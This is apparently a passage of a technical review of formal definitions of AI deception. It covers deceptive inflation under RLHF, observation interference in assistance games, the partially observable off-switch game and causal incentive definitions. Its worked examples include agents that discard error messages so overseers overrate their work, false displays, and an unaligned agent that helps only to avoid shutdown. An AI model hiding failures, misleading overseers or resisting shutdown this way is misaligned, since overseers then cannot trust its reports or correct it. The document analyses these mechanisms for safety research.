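*Truth and Deception* (2026) presents an economic model in which a sender reports to a receiver and both adapt to each other. The sender may incur separate costs for lying and for deceiving. If the sender exaggerates by a predictable amount, the receiver subtracts it and forms an undistorted belief, so the exaggeration does not by itself add to the expected cost of deception. A higher cost of deception makes the reports more informative, but it also increases the average exaggeration, because the receiver relies more on the reports and the sender therefore gains more by inflating them.

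An agent under a belief-based penalty could drift in the same direction with an overseer who knows its habits. Its reports would become more useful to that overseer but less literally true, and they would mislead a new overseer who took them at face value. In the economic model, even a very small cost of lying changes the outcome sharply. Without that cost, the sender can at best reveal a coarse category that contains the truth. A designer who wants reports that people unfamiliar with the agent can also use would need a second penalty for statements that are literally false.

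## Definition by inflating the overseer's estimate of how well things went

Belief misalignment compares a listener's beliefs about a list of facts with the truth. An overseer who trains an agent usually reports much less than a list of beliefs, often only which of two pieces of work looked better. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines deception in terms of the overseer's overall judgment of the work. Roughly, an agent deceives if, compared with some alternative policy, the overseer overestimates its results by more and also rates them higher.

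### Ratings based on part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. Human overseers compare pairs of examples of the agent's behavior, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the agent to score well under the reward model. Earlier analyses assumed that the overseer sees everything that happened. Lang and colleagues instead assume that the agent sees the full state at each step while the overseer sees only part of it.

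In the main example, the agent installs software on a computer and the overseer reads a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If an installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. An overseer who thinks the agent probably didn't try will rate the log too highly.

Real overseers make mistakes of this kind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People rating the hand from video sometimes approved when it was only in front of the ball. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses a similar model for evaluators who lack the time and capacity to assess everything an agent did.

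### Believed return and the two errors

Let *s* be the full sequence of states in one episode and G(s) its true return, the sum of the rewards by the overseer's own standards. The overseer sees only O(s), the observations that the sequence produces, and assigns a probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each sequence s′ that might lie behind them. The believed return is the average under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′

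The overseer prefers the first of two logs with probability σ(β × (G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂))). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a larger β makes the choices more consistent. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the overseer had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G.

The overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ of an episode are

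E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging over the episodes that a policy π produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). In the same way, J(π) is the policy's average true return and J_obs(π) its average believed return. Lang and colleagues then define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- π shows *deceptive inflation* if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref);
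- π shows *overjustification* if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Overjustification means that an agent gives up real value while reducing the overseer's underestimate of how well things went. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning, but uses the whole hour to explain. The advisor learns more about last week's work, but the project suffers.

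### Hiding a failed installation

In the software example, the agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts another *r*, because the overseer dislikes hidden errors.

Suppose *r* is 1 and CUDA installs half the time. When the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the overseer thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers or to have hidden a failed CUDA installation. A hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 6 = −5, but the overseer values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, an overestimate of 3. Hidden failures occur in half the episodes, so the average overestimation error is 1.5.

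| Policy | True return J | Believed return J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| drivers only | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| try CUDA, log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| try CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The second policy would serve the overseer best, but training on the ratings selects the third. Discarding errors is deceptive inflation relative to logging everything, because it increases both the overestimation error and the return the overseer believes the agent achieved.

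A more suspicious overseer can prevent this. Discarding errors no longer benefits the agent once the overseer's probability of a hidden failure exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here. But suspicion can also lower the true return. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1. An overseer who is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure estimates the return at −4.4. Logging everything has a true and believed return of −2.5, so training selects that policy. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the overseer can then see from the log that nothing was hidden. This is overjustification, because the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true return falls by 3.5.

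No level of suspicion leads to the best policy when the chance of success is above zero but below a third. Discarding errors always looks better than stopping, because it leaves the same log when the installation fails and a much better one when it succeeds.

Lang and colleagues also ran the example with a simulated overseer, and the trained policies switched at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. The result confirms the mechanism but, because the environment has only seven states, doesn't show how often the mechanism occurs in practice.

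### Why one of the two failures must occur

The central theorem compares a policy π_obs that gets the best ratings with a policy π* that actually performs best, where neither policy is best on both measures. If each state always produces the same observation, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. In any episode at least one of the two errors is zero, so G_obs(s) − G(s) = E⁺(s) − E⁻(s). Averaging over episodes gives

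J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

The left side is how much better a policy looks than it is. It is larger for π_obs than for π*, because π_obs has the higher believed return and the lower true return. The right side must therefore be larger for π_obs too, which requires a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. A higher overestimation error together with the higher believed return is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower true return is overjustification.

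This argument applies to any two policies that the ratings put in the wrong order. The other assumptions are fixed observations, unlimited comparisons, and an overseer who chooses by the formula above. They serve to show that RLHF would arrive at π_obs. Lang and colleagues concede that people don't choose by this formula, but they call the assumption optimistic because they expect real overseers to cause problems at least as bad. They add that the result also holds for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

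The restatement of the theorem in the paper's appendix omits the condition that π* is not also best by the ratings, and the theorem is false without it. For example, if the overseer's suspicion in the first CUDA case is exactly 5/6, discarding errors and logging everything have the same believed return. Discarding errors still has a lower true return and still causes overestimation, but it doesn't look better than logging everything, so it meets neither definition.

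The theorem depends on the definitions being broad enough to cover every way ratings can go wrong. It therefore can't show that either definition matches what people mean by deception.

### What a constraint on inflation would forbid

Lang and colleagues use the definition to explain a training failure, and their reference is the truly best policy. A constraint would exclude any policy that shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference the designer picks, without requiring any finding about the agent's intentions. The condition on J_obs resembles the benefit to the signaller in *AI Deception*, but it requires only that the agent look better, whether or not it was trying to.

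Deceptive inflation doesn't require the agent to do harm either. If the overseer minds hidden failures no more than visible ones, so that *r* is 0, discarding errors and logging everything have the same true return. Discarding errors is still deceptive inflation, because the overseer still overestimates how well things went when something fails. Discarding routine messages to save the overseer's time would not count, as long as it doesn't make bad outcomes look better.

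An agent can violate the constraint through silence. In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library whose installer reports only errors by default. An overseer who sees no message about NumPy is 90% confident that it installed quietly. An agent trained on this overseer's ratings installs Python and skips NumPy. The overseer overestimates the result by 4.5, which is 90% of NumPy's value of 5. The agent spent no effort on looking good, but its behavior also meets the definition of overjustification, because the underestimation error and the true return are both lower than if it had attempted the installation.

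This definition does not count silence that makes the agent look worse as deception. The agent that stops after the drivers could have added a line to the log saying that it stopped there, and without that line the overseer undervalues its work by 3 on average. An agent that conceals its successes to seem less capable also increases only the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues call an increase in either error misleading, but they define a deceptive form only for overestimation. This is a serious gap for an overseer who wants to know what an agent can do.

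The definition also excludes false beliefs that don't affect the estimated value. A successful CUDA installation is worth the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the overseer can be wrong about whether it did while both estimation errors stay at zero. Belief misalignment would count this mistake if the designer had included that fact in the list. Mistakes within an episode can also cancel out, because only the total return counts.

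The choice of reference policy creates another loophole. When CUDA has a 10% chance of success and the overseer is 90% suspicious, discarding errors has an average overestimation error of 0.54 and a believed return of −2.86, compared with −2.5 for logging everything. Discarding errors isn't deceptive inflation relative to logging everything, because it looks worse, but it is relative to stopping after the drivers. In general, an agent that does poorer work than the reference policy can hide some of its failures without breaking the rule, as long as it still looks worse.

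The agent in the model sees the full state, so it makes no honest mistakes, but the definition can still be applied to them. Suppose the database assistant uses a checking tool that is wrong one night in ten. The overseer lets the assistant go on after "intact", switches it off after "damaged", and correctly treats reports as 90% reliable. On 2% of all nights, the assistant honestly reports damaged records as intact, and the overseer expects 8.1 when the true value is −60. The average overestimation error is about 1.4, and the average believed return is 6. Both would be 0 if the assistant stayed silent, because the overseer would switch it off every time. Under the definition, the honest assistant is therefore guilty of deceptive inflation relative to silence, even though the company earns 6 more per night on average and the overseer's estimates are right on average.

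The same assistant passes when the reference is a perfectly accurate reporter. If the overseer places 90% trust in both, the perfect reporter has a higher believed return, about 6.5, because it never raises a false alarm. A designer who wants honest but fallible reports should therefore not use silence as the reference.

Penalizing the agent by subtracting the overestimation error from the ratings has a different weakness. By the equation in the proof, J_obs − Ē⁺ equals J − Ē⁻, so an agent trained this way maximizes the true return minus the underestimation error. This works in the first CUDA case, where logging everything scores 3.5 and discarding errors scores 3. In the second case, logging everything scores −2.5 and stopping after the drivers scores −4.4, so the agent still makes the pointless attempt. Adding the underestimation error back would fix this, but the result is J, and a designer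 who could compute J would not need the ratings.

### Finding out what the overseer believes

Computing deceptive inflation requires the overseer's belief function B and the true return G. In a test with planted failures, the designer may know both well enough. In ordinary training, G is unknown, and the designer collects ratings to learn it.

Lang and colleagues ask how much the ratings would reveal about G if B were known exactly. Two return functions lead the overseer to the same choices if, apart from an added constant, their difference averages to zero under the overseer's belief for every possible log. Suppose that after a successful CUDA installation the overseer thinks it equally likely that the agent had or hadn't arranged to discard errors. Adding 100 to the value of success with errors discarded and subtracting 100 from the value of success without discarding them wouldn't change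 the overseer's choices. A learner that selected this return function would train the agent to discard errors, even with a perfect model of the overseer.

In the NumPy example the ratings determine the return function completely. Lang and colleagues prove that when this holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. They also tested four cases across the two examples in which ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy. Taking the overseer's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the CUDA case in the table above, the agent kept discarding errors.

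However, nobody forms probabilities over complete histories of a computer system, so Lang and Forré replace these with a list of features that matter to the overseer. In each episode, each feature has a true strength λ and a strength ε that the overseer perceives, and the overseer values it with weight R. The true return is the sum of λ × R over the features, and the believed return is the sum of ε × R. The overseer's error is the sum of (ε − λ) × R, so an unnoticed security flaw (λ = 1, ε = 0) with a weight of −8 leads to an overestimate of 8.

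Their coding example shows when a designer can infer the weights from the overseer's ratings. The overseer cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, and rates four pieces of code. One contains a security flaw that the overseer misses. Because the overseer believes that none of the four has a security flaw, the ratings carry no information about the weight of such flaws, and a return function that *rewards* them fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code with a security flaw that the overseer notices lets the designer infer this weight. The overseer still misses the earlier flaw, but this no longer matters as long as the designer knows what the overseer perceived in each case.

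Lang and Forré relax this demanding requirement by letting the designer use a richer model that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. If the ratings leave no ambiguity in the richer model, they determine the correct return function, and the designer doesn't need to identify the overseer's actual beliefs. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build such models from the internal representations of large AI models. A richer model also tends to leave more ambiguity, so it may need more ratings or further assumptions about what the overseer values.

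The overseer's beliefs can also change during training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. An overseer's suspicion of an empty log probably depends on such beliefs too, so a belief function estimated at the start of a project may be out of date once the agent has improved.

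Research on inferring beliefs from behavior faces the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how their choice of serve affects their chance of winning. This worked because the researchers could treat the players' rewards as known. Inferring rewards instead requires assumptions, such as that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimated rewards can be wrong even when the model fits the behavior perfectly. A designer working from an overseer's ratings usually knows neither the overseer's beliefs nor their rewards.

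One way around this, which Lang and colleagues mention, is to mix many cheap ratings of partial records with a few expensive ratings of complete ones. If the same overseer scored an episode before and after seeing the full record, the difference would estimate the overestimation error directly, without a model of the overseer's beliefs. This would work only for episodes that a person can judge correctly once everything is visible. In Lang and Forré's example, an overseer may read every line of an attempted mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

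## An assistant that hides observations in order to help

The agent in the previous example discarded error messages because it scored better when the overseer did not see its failures. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant with exactly the human's goals can sometimes serve her best by reducing what she sees. A rule against hiding observations can therefore make an assistant less helpful, however well it has been trained to share her goals.

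### Assistance games and interference

An assistance game has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who receive the same payoff. Only the human knows the preferences that determine it, so the assistant has to learn them from her behavior. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a small example. In the partially observable version, each player also sees only part of the state. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher average payoff.

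Emmons and colleagues define interference by comparing what two actions would let the human learn. One signal is less informative than another if someone with the second could produce the first from it, possibly by adding randomness, without knowing the true state. For example, a log without its error lines is less informative than the full log, because anyone with the full log could delete those lines. An action is *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff, but given the human a strictly more informative signal. An assistant that cuts the power to a camera to put out a fire doesn't interfere if it couldn't have put out the fire with the camera running.

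With finitely many states and observations, this comparison can be made by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities. The designer needs a model of what each action lets the human see, but doesn't need to know what the human believes or what the assistant intends.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still work out correct probabilities from whatever she sees. The assistant's interference may leave her less certain, but not systematically wrong. A human who takes her observations at face value could be systematically wrong.

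### Passing on what the assistant knows

Sharing the human's goals often makes the assistant more open. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log she should skip the experiment and get 0, but with one she can run it only after a success and get 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, although this exposes its failures. More generally, if the human can work out everything the assistant has observed from her observations, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.

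The first reason to interfere is that the assistant may know something the human doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions, only some of which work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can't send her a message and can only remove entries from the list. Choosing a working version gives a reward of 1, and choosing any other gives 0. If two of the six versions on the list work, she has a one in three chance of picking a working version from the full list. If the assistant removes the other four, she is certain to succeed. Each removal is an interfering action because anyone with the full list could have removed the same entries. She doesn't need to know about the removals, because she can choose from the short list as if it were complete.

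This only appears to contradict a standard result of decision theory, that free information can't hurt a rational person deciding alone, because she can always ignore it. That result assumes that nothing else changes when she gets the information, but here showing her the full list also removes the assistant's selection. The assistant chose the entries on the short list according to what it knew, so she could infer from them which versions work.

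Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which compares whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have behaved differently, with the same effects, and given a human who knows its policy a strictly more informative signal. Removing the incompatible versions doesn't interfere in this sense, because nobody could work out from the full list which versions are compatible.

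They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere with observations. The argument resembles the one for a person deciding alone. If the assistant switched to a more informative signal, the human could mentally reduce it to the old signal and act as before, so the pair would lose nothing.

Interfering actions are also unnecessary if the assistant can send the human everything it has observed without penalty, since some optimal pair of policies then avoids them altogether. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter for assistants that can write to their users, because real messages take time to read and people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

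### Learning what the human wants

In the second case, the human has the private information. She is choosing between two computers on a cluster that both run on ordinary processors (CPUs), one from AMD and one from Intel. Later the assistant must choose between a CPU machine and a graphics (GPU) machine for her, and it doesn't know which she prefers. It can make one of the two CPU machines appear to be a GPU machine and watch which she picks.

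The first choice is worth at most 1 to her, and the later one is worth 10 if the assistant gets it right. If both preferences are equally likely, guessing earns 5 on average, so the false display adds 5 to the later choice and takes at most 1 from the first. The display counts as interference under both definitions. The theorem about optimal pairs still holds, because she could signal her preference with a code, such as picking the first machine to mean "GPU". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since she would have to ignore which machine she wants.

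This is much closer to ordinary deception than the shortened list is. To influence the human's choice, the assistant shows her a machine that doesn't exist. She may still have correct probabilities if she knows that the assistant sometimes does this, but a user who has never heard of the practice will believe the display.

### Sparing the human a hard choice

The third reason is human error, which applies even when neither player has private information. Emmons and colleagues use a common model called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff). A larger β means fewer mistakes, and mistakes that lose more expected payoff are less likely.

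Suppose she must run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which option is better. Let β be 1:

- With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0 and chooses wrongly 1.8% of the time. Her average payoff is 3.928.
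- With the manual, she almost never errs when the better option is worth 7, but errs 27% of the time when it is worth 1. Her average payoff is 3.862.

The assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual. In the model, the human makes more mistakes when she has the manual because she learns from it that the choice hardly matters. Emmons and colleagues suggest instead that the manual is more complicated and so easier to misread, but its length plays no part in the calculation.

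The result also depends on β. The manual is better when β is below about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in any single decision, a sufficiently error-prone human does at least as well with the extra information. An assistant that hides information for this reason would need a good estimate of how its overseer makes mistakes.

They also simulated a game with five products, each worth the sum of two values drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first value of every product, and the assistant knows the second value of some. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, starting with those whose second value it expects to be lowest, and the human chooses from the rest by the values she sees. The paper plots average payoffs from 30,000 simulated trials. The table gives exact averages for the two extremes of human reliability, calculated from the rules of the game.

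| Products hidden | Human picks at random, assistant knows 2 values | Human picks the best she sees, assistant knows 0 | Same, assistant knows 2 | Same, assistant knows 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

When the human picks at random, the assistant should hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. When she picks well, hiding products helps only if the assistant knows something she doesn't, and the gain is small. The simulations, which involve no human subjects, show the same pattern. The assistant in the game has no other way to share what it knows.

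### More information for the human, less waiting

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping an overseer better informed can make an assistant less willing to wait for her decision. As in the original game, the assistant can act, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off, but now each player sees only part of the state. If the human's observations include everything relevant that the assistant has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. Between that case and the opposite one, more information can make the assistant wait more or less.

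In their example, the assistant has code that deletes files. The human's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely. Only the assistant sees the code's type. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and the payoff from not running it is 0.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
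| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version. She approves on version 2 and refuses on version 1, where running the code loses on average. With code A, waiting earns 1 on average and acting without her earns 2/3, so the assistant waits. It also waits with code B, and the overall average is 1.

If she can see the full version, she also approves on 1.1, because of the gain from code B. This is backwards for code A, which loses 2 where she approves and gains 1 where she refuses. Waiting with code A now earns only 1/3, while acting still earns 2/3, so the assistant stops waiting when it has code A. The overall average rises to 4/3.

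Garber and colleagues also show that more information can never lower the best payoff the two can achieve together, so the human in this example earns more but loses a chance to say no. If the assistant always waited, the better-informed human would earn 7/6, still more than the original 1. A designer who values the off switch for other reasons could require waiting and accept the loss of 1/6. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes a related approach to this game by ranking deference and truthfulness above the task.

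Communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant has three possible observations, one of them common. The assistant always waits if it can send no information or if it can report all three observations. If it has only two messages, the games can be designed so that it waits arbitrarily rarely, because its best plan is to act without waiting when it sees the common observation and use the messages to report the other two.

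In another example, an assistant that could choose what the human sees would do better to give her less detail. She reasons correctly from what she sees, and her only mistake is to draw no conclusion from the assistant's choice to wait. Giving her a more detailed observation lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, because she then refuses in a case where the assistant would have waited only if the action was good.

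### What a constraint should forbid

A designer could ban interfering actions, ban interfering policies, or ban only conduct that leaves the human with a lower payoff than she would get if the assistant showed her everything. These rules differ in what they prohibit in the three cases from Emmons and colleagues.

| Conduct | Ban on interfering actions | Ban on interfering policies | Ban on lower payoffs |
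| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| removing incompatible versions from the list | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| showing a CPU machine as a GPU machine | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| giving the summary instead of the manual, β = 1 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

The ban on interfering actions doesn't rely on the assistant's judgment of what is good for the overseer, and an auditor can check it one action at a time. But it would rule out much of what makes an assistant useful. An overseer of a long job can't read every line of output, and any summary shown in place of the full output is less informative. The ban on lower payoffs allows good summaries but also allows false displays whenever the assistant correctly calculates that they help. The earlier exemption for beneficial lies under task regret has the same problem, and these examples show that it can arise even when the agent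 is unselfish and calculates correctly.

The ban on interfering policies is a possible compromise, but it assumes that the overseer knows the policy. A new overseer may think that the versions missing from the shortened list don't exist. She will still install one that works, but belief misalignment would count her false beliefs about the others if the designer had included those facts. The ban also requires a lot of openness. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that knows a door is locked interferes by not trying to open it, because a visible attempt would inform the human and change nothing else. Silence about damaged records would also count as interference if reporting them had no downside.

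Neither version of interference is a rule against lying. Once the database assistant chooses to say "intact" or "damaged", the overseer hears that word whatever the state of the records, so the two messages are equally informative as actions. If the assistant could have forwarded the raw check log instead, without any drawback, both messages interfere, whether they are true or false. A policy of always saying "intact" interferes if the assistant can see the damage, because the overseer would learn more from honest reports. But a policy of saying "damaged" when the records are intact and "intact" when they are damaged doesn't interfere, because an overseer who knows the code can work out the state of the records. An agent that denies a report it hasn't read doesn't interfere either, unless it could have forwarded the report.

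Emmons and colleagues list further defects in their definition of interference, which they consider minor because they don't affect the theorems. For example, hiding a fact can count as interference even if the human already knows it. Conversely, replacing a new fact with one the human already knows doesn't count if no available action would have shown her both. An agent constrained by this definition could exploit the second defect by filling the overseer's screen with familiar facts.

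The strongest argument for banning more than deception that lowers the payoff is that the payoff may not match what the human wants. Garber and colleagues warn that it may not capture everything the human cares about, so policies that are optimal in the model can still be undesirable. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent may not value learning about human preferences, and that even one that does may not learn the real ones. An assistant that had learned the wrong preferences would hide the wrong things and still calculate that it was helping. If it also hid the evidence of its mistake, the overseer would have trouble correcting it.

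Emmons and colleagues reply that not all interference is bad, and suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. In the list of versions, the assistant could state that it has hidden four incompatible versions and provide a button to show them, which would keep nearly all the benefit. Disclosure is harder with the false GPU machine, because telling the human which machine is false would send her back to choosing between AMD and Intel. The assistant could ask for her preference instead, and Emmons and colleagues prove that free messages in both directions remove the need for interference in that case too. They object that asking before every decision would be cumbersome when there are many, but a designer who bans false displays has to accept that inconvenience.

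## Definition by the incentive to keep the overseer from acting on the truth

Observation interference concerns what an assistant lets the human see. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, instead look at what the human does, and ask whether she would have acted differently had she seen the truth. Their definition doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, because people disagree about whether AI systems have any. It accounts for beliefs only through their effect on a player's actions.

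### Influence, signalling and deception

The definition applies at a Nash equilibrium of a game in which an agent and an overseer both make decisions. It uses three incentives:

- The agent has an *incentive to influence* the overseer's decision if some other policy would be worse for the agent and would lead her to decide differently, whichever best response to it she chose.
- The agent has an *incentive to signal* a fact to her if it has an incentive to influence her decision, but would have none, at any equilibrium, if she could see the fact before deciding.
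- The agent has an *incentive to deceive* her about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it and she would also have decided differently on seeing it, given the agent's actual policy.

A decision counts as different if it differs at least some of the time.

The signalling condition distinguishes between the ways an agent can affect the overseer. If an assistant bribes her to let it continue, the bribe works even when she can see whether the records are damaged. The assistant therefore has an incentive to influence her, but none to signal the damage.

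To model an overseer who sees the fact, Ward and colleagues add an arrow from the fact to her decision in the causal graph and recompute her best response. The fact can't be something her decision affects, because the graph would then contain a loop. The definition therefore doesn't directly cover a false impression of what the assistant will do after she lets it continue. To cover that, a designer would have to represent the assistant's plans as a fact that exists before her decision, as the paper's main example does.

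If the overseer already sees a fact whenever she decides, the added arrow changes nothing, so no agent can have an incentive to signal that fact to her or to deceive her about it.

### The shutdown game

In this game an AI agent is either aligned with human preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), with equal probability. The agent knows which it is. It chooses whether to help humans (D_S = 1) or not (D_S = −1). The overseer sees this choice, and either lets the agent run (D_T = 1) or shuts it down (D_T = −1). The payoffs are

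U_S = V × D_S + 10 × D_T for the agent

U_T = V × D_T for the overseer

An aligned agent likes helping and an unaligned one dislikes it, but both care ten times as much about staying on. The overseer wants to run aligned agents and shut down unaligned ones.

Suppose the agent helps only if it is aligned. The overseer then does best to run agents that help and shut down those that don't. Against that policy, an unaligned agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing to help and −1 + 10 = 9 by helping, so it helps too. Once both types help, the overseer learns nothing from seeing help, and she gets 0 on average whether she runs the agent or shuts it down. Running every agent that helps is still a best response, so the two policies are in equilibrium.

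| Case | Aligned agent gets | Unaligned agent gets | Overseer gets on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both types help (equilibrium) | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| the agent helps only if aligned | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| both types help, but the overseer sees the type | 11 | −11 | 1 |

The agent has an incentive to influence the overseer. If it helped only when aligned, it would do worse, and she would shut it down half the time instead of never. If she could see its type, she would run aligned agents and shut down unaligned ones whatever they did, so the agent could no longer influence her. It therefore has an incentive to signal its type, in the paper's sense, although its policy conceals the type. Ward and colleagues point out that the term also covers a reason to withhold information. Finally, an overseer who saw the type would shut down half of the agents she now lets run, so the agent has an incentive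 to deceive her.

### An accurate prediction that nobody can read

The second example, SmartVault, comes from a story by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A vault contains a diamond half the time, and an AI agent sees whether the diamond is there. The agent can say "diamond" or "no diamond", or give an accurate prediction in coordinates so precise that no human can understand them. It earns 1 for the coordinates and 0 for either plain statement. A human then guesses whether the diamond is there and earns 1 if she is right.

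The agent always gives the coordinates, and the human is right half the time. Plain true statements would earn the agent less and let her guess correctly every time, so the agent has an incentive to influence her guess. If she could see into the vault, she would be right whatever the agent said. All the conditions hold, so the agent has an incentive to deceive her.

Yet the agent gains nothing from her mistakes, because its payoff doesn't depend on her guess. The definition in *AI Deception* would not count this case, since it requires a benefit to the signaller. "Incentive" is misleading here because the influence condition requires only that some worse policy would have changed the decision, and the agent may not care about the decision. Ward and colleagues call this deception as a side effect and suggest separating it from intentional deception, for which their 2024 paper on intention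 offers a behavioral test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a later definition from the same line of work, and credits it with distinguishing deception from concealment and unintentional misleading.

The difference also matters for prevention. An agent that didn't care about being shut down would help only if it was aligned, so the overseer would learn its type. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests a kind of training that removes the causal path from the overseer's decision to the agent's payoff. This training would therefore work in the shutdown game but not in SmartVault, which has no such path.

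The human's failure to understand the coordinates is built into the model's definition of the agent's actions. Giving coordinates counts as the same action whether or not the diamond is there, so it can't convey anything. If the modeler listed the coordinates of a present diamond and of a missing one as separate actions, a human who best-responds would decode them perfectly and the deception would disappear. A designer who worries about unintelligible reports therefore has to model the overseer's limits explicitly.

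### Withholding a report unread

In the third example, an AI agent in a nuclear command system can pass on or withhold a secret intelligence report that it hasn't read. The report correctly states whether another country is about to attack. The probability of an attack is p. The human wants to launch if and only if there is an attack, and gets 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The agent gets 1 if she doesn't launch and −1 if she does, whether or not there is an attack.

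With the report, the human launches exactly when there is an attack, and the agent gets 1 − 2p on average. Without it, she launches if the prior probability p is above 0.5 and doesn't if it is below.

| Probability of attack | Agent gets if it passes the report on | Agent gets if it withholds it | Human gets with the report | Human gets without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
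| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

At 0.6 the agent passes the report on because it might prevent a launch. The agent has an incentive to signal the report's contents but none to deceive, since the human acts as she would if she had seen them directly. At 0.4 the agent withholds the report, and the human never launches, although with the report she would have launched 40% of the time. The agent now has an incentive to deceive her, even though its aim is the same as at 0.6.

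The agent at 0.4 doesn't know whether an attack is coming, and it assigns an attack the same probability as the human does. A definition that compares her belief with the truth as the agent sees it would not classify this as deception. A constraint built on the 2022 definition would require the agent to pass on information it doesn't have.

### Truthful policies

Ward and colleagues also define the conduct they would prefer, truthful signalling. A policy *truthfully signals* a fact if, whichever best response the other players choose, the target acts in a way that would also be a best response for her if she had seen the fact. In the shutdown game, helping only when aligned and helping only when unaligned are both truthful, because an overseer who knows the policy can work out the AI's type in either case. As with observation interference, a reliable code is acceptable even if its literal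 meaning is false.

In a two-player game, an agent with an incentive to signal a fact at an equilibrium has an incentive to deceive about that fact exactly when its policy isn't truthful. If the policy is truthful, the overseer acts as though she had seen the fact, so the agent has no incentive to deceive. Conversely, if the agent has no incentive to deceive, the overseer's equilibrium policy must be as good for her as anything she could do after seeing the fact. Her other best responses earn her the same, so they would also be best responses if she had seen the fact, and the agent's policy is therefore truthful.

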